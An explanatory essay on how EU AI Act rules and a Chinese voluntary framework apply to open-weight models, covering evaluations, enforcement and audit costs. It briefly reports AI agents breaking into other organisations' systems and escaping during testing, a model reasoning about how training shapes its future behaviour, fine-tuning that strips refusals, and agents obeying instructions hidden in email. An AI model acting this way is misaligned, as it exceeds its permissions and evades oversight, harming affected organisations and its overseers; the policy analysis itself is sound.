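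The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody suitable, it may proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test for biological or hacking risks, so this exception could apply quite often.

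### Terms for published weights

The Code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest holding back the weights at first as one possible precaution. If the risks later become unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". K3's developer can take the model off its own website but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

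Some terms are easier on open developers. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against theft, but this duty ends when they publish the weights, and it never applies to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. Signatories may also give evaluators access after release by publishing the weights, although evaluators then get a version with fewer safeguards only if the developer publishes that too.

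People who modify a model can become its legal provider, with duties of their own, only if they change it significantly. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that, so the person most responsible for a dangerous copy would usually have no duty under these rules to evaluate it.

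### Who signed

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French open-weight developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which together have published many of the most widely used open-weight models, are not on the list. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

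A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. If its model poses systemic risk and it offers the model in the EU, Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the article doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators, and the Act's introductory text refers to "internal or independent external testing", so Moonshot could argue that its own testing of K3 is enough. Signatories accept a stricter duty but gain some predictability, because the European Commission promised when it invited signatures that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

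### Enforcement since August 2026

Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They do not seem to have weakened the duties for general-purpose models, and enforcement of those duties began on schedule on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model, require safety measures, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note from the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission its own independent evaluations.

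That last power could matter most for open models, because the AI Office could hire someone to test K3's published weights without waiting for Moonshot's cooperation. But the office has limited capacity. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more.

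The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that requests had covered external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models.

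According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, since some lawyers think its research exemption applies to them. The answer will also matter to open-weight developers, who test and use their models internally before releasing them.

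The known steps so far are questions rather than penalties. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories also complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

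It is hard to tell how much outside evaluation the Code has produced. METR has published findings about Anthropic, and Transluce plans to publish on OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, but their assessors worked under agreements separate from it. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, so the public usually can't see which outside tests a company counts towards the Code or how often it has used an exception.

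### A voluntary framework from China

Z.ai, which has not signed the Code, helped write an alternative for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out recommendations from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework appeared in November 2026 and covers only models close to the frontier.

Tse and colleagues propose tests that are in some respects more specific than the Code's. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it, and they consider testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before release. They say audits of open-weight systems need full access to weights and internal activity. They would also set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't add filters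 or block users after release.

Tse and colleagues are less demanding about who does the testing. They reserve the strongest measures, including third-party audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models that match the best closed ones need standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance, and those well below need only lighter checks and self-governance. Since open models have usually trailed closed ones, few would need a third-party audit. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release as a useful practice, but they don't say which models this must apply to.

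The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green model freely, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and finally it released the weights. Z.ai helped write this account, but the sequence does give outsiders a chance to find problems while the company can still fix them.

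The list of risks deliberately leaves out loss of control, because the contributors see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This omission is awkward for Z.ai because Højmark and Newman had reported a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. Publishing the weights may not increase that risk, but it means the developer can no longer correct the model for everyone. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control.

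Tse and colleagues ask developers for detailed public documentation, including what kind of monitoring they apply to a model's hidden reasoning. They also suggest sharing warnings across the industry, but don't set deadlines. The Code, by comparison, requires signatories to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role.

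Once a model is released, the framework relies on hosting companies, model-sharing sites and people who build on the model to manage their own part of the risk. It does not specify who is responsible when someone modifies the model to do harm. It also sets no penalty for a developer that ignores its advice, so the consequences would be criticism and perhaps lost customers. A signatory that ignores the Code can at least expect questions from the AI Office and, if it has broken the Act, a fine.

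### Should release depend on demonstrated safety?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that developers should publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Its strongest reason is that nobody can undo a release. It also points out that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a similar one. According to the report, Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

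Testing before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that does €1 million of harm a month. The developer of a closed model fixes the flaw after two months, but people keep using the flawed open version for two years. The expected harm is €200,000 for the closed model and €2.4 million for the open one. A test that catches half of such flaws before release would prevent €100,000 of expected harm for the closed model and €1.2 million for the open one.

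There is evidence of lasting harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Thiel had feared that Stable Diffusion would lead to this.

It is unclear what would count as a demonstration. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods of making it forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering such knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer, but users can still supply the missing information themselves. If no safeguard reliably survives tampering, a developer can show only that its model is too weak to do serious damage even without safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. Fewer models would pass that test as they become more capable. Özcan and colleagues might accept that result, but people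 who think open models mainly help defenders and researchers would see it as a gradual ban on open models.

### The burden on open developers

Opponents of mandatory audits fear that the audits would burden open developers more than closed ones. Their best argument is that the two would face different tests. A closed developer has to show that its service is safe with filters and monitoring in place, while an open developer has to consider every version of the model that others might make. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models and several more changes that such an assessment should cover. This takes more work, and the model is more likely to fail. If the developer then keeps the weights private, outside researchers also lose access to them, including those who would have found the model's flaws.

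The direct cost of an audit looks manageable for a model above the EU's threshold. A modern chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Brundage and colleagues put their cheapest kind of audit at $300,000 to $600,000, or 2 to 4% of that training cost. A thorough worst-case test would cost more, but the $14 million excludes salaries and failed training runs, which make the total cost of developing the model much higher.

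The same audit is a heavier burden on a smaller company. It would take 3 to 6% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 million, and almost nothing at one earning $10 billion. The maximum fine is also harsher on small companies, since €15 million is 15% of a turnover of €100 million. The Code of Practice makes some allowance for smaller companies, which may give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for support in arranging outside evaluations.

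So the objection is much stronger for a university or start-up than for Meta or Alibaba, which can afford auditors whether or not they publish weights. Mistral's signature suggests that an open-weight developer can accept the Code, though it doesn't show what compliance costs. Better evidence would be how much developers paid to comply, and how many delayed or cancelled a release because of the expense.

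### Why a free model may not pay for its own repair

Even a developer that could afford an audit may have little reason to buy one. A scandal can drive customers away from a company that sells access to a closed model. If a company gives the weights away instead, other companies can earn much of the money from hosting the model, while most of the harm from a flaw falls on users and third parties. Rivals can also read a published audit for free.

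If the developer cares only about its own income, it will pay for an audit and repair when

*p* × *s* × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that an unrepaired flaw causes a scandal, *s* is the share of the model's revenue it would then lose, *R* is that revenue and *C* is the cost of the work. Suppose that *p* is 20%, *s* is 10% and the work costs €500,000. It pays only if the model brings in more than €25 million. The harm to other people doesn't appear in the formula at all.

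A credible penalty gives a developer a financial reason to get an outside evaluation. A 5% chance of a €15 million fine costs the developer €750,000 on average, enough to justify the evaluation even if the model earns nothing. But the penalty is credible only if the developer expects the Commission to discover the failure and collect the fine. A company with few staff, assets or customers in Europe might not expect either.

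A developer has even less incentive to repair a released model than to audit it, because it has to pay for more training and can't make anyone switch to the repaired version. It may reasonably prefer to spend the money on its next model, where the correction will reach everyone who downloads it.

Some open-weight developers do have commercial reasons to work on safety. Moonshot sells access to K3, and a bank choosing a supplier may ask about safety. These reasons encourage developers to fix problems that paying customers notice, such as an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email. They give developers much less reason to protect people who might be harmed by a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.
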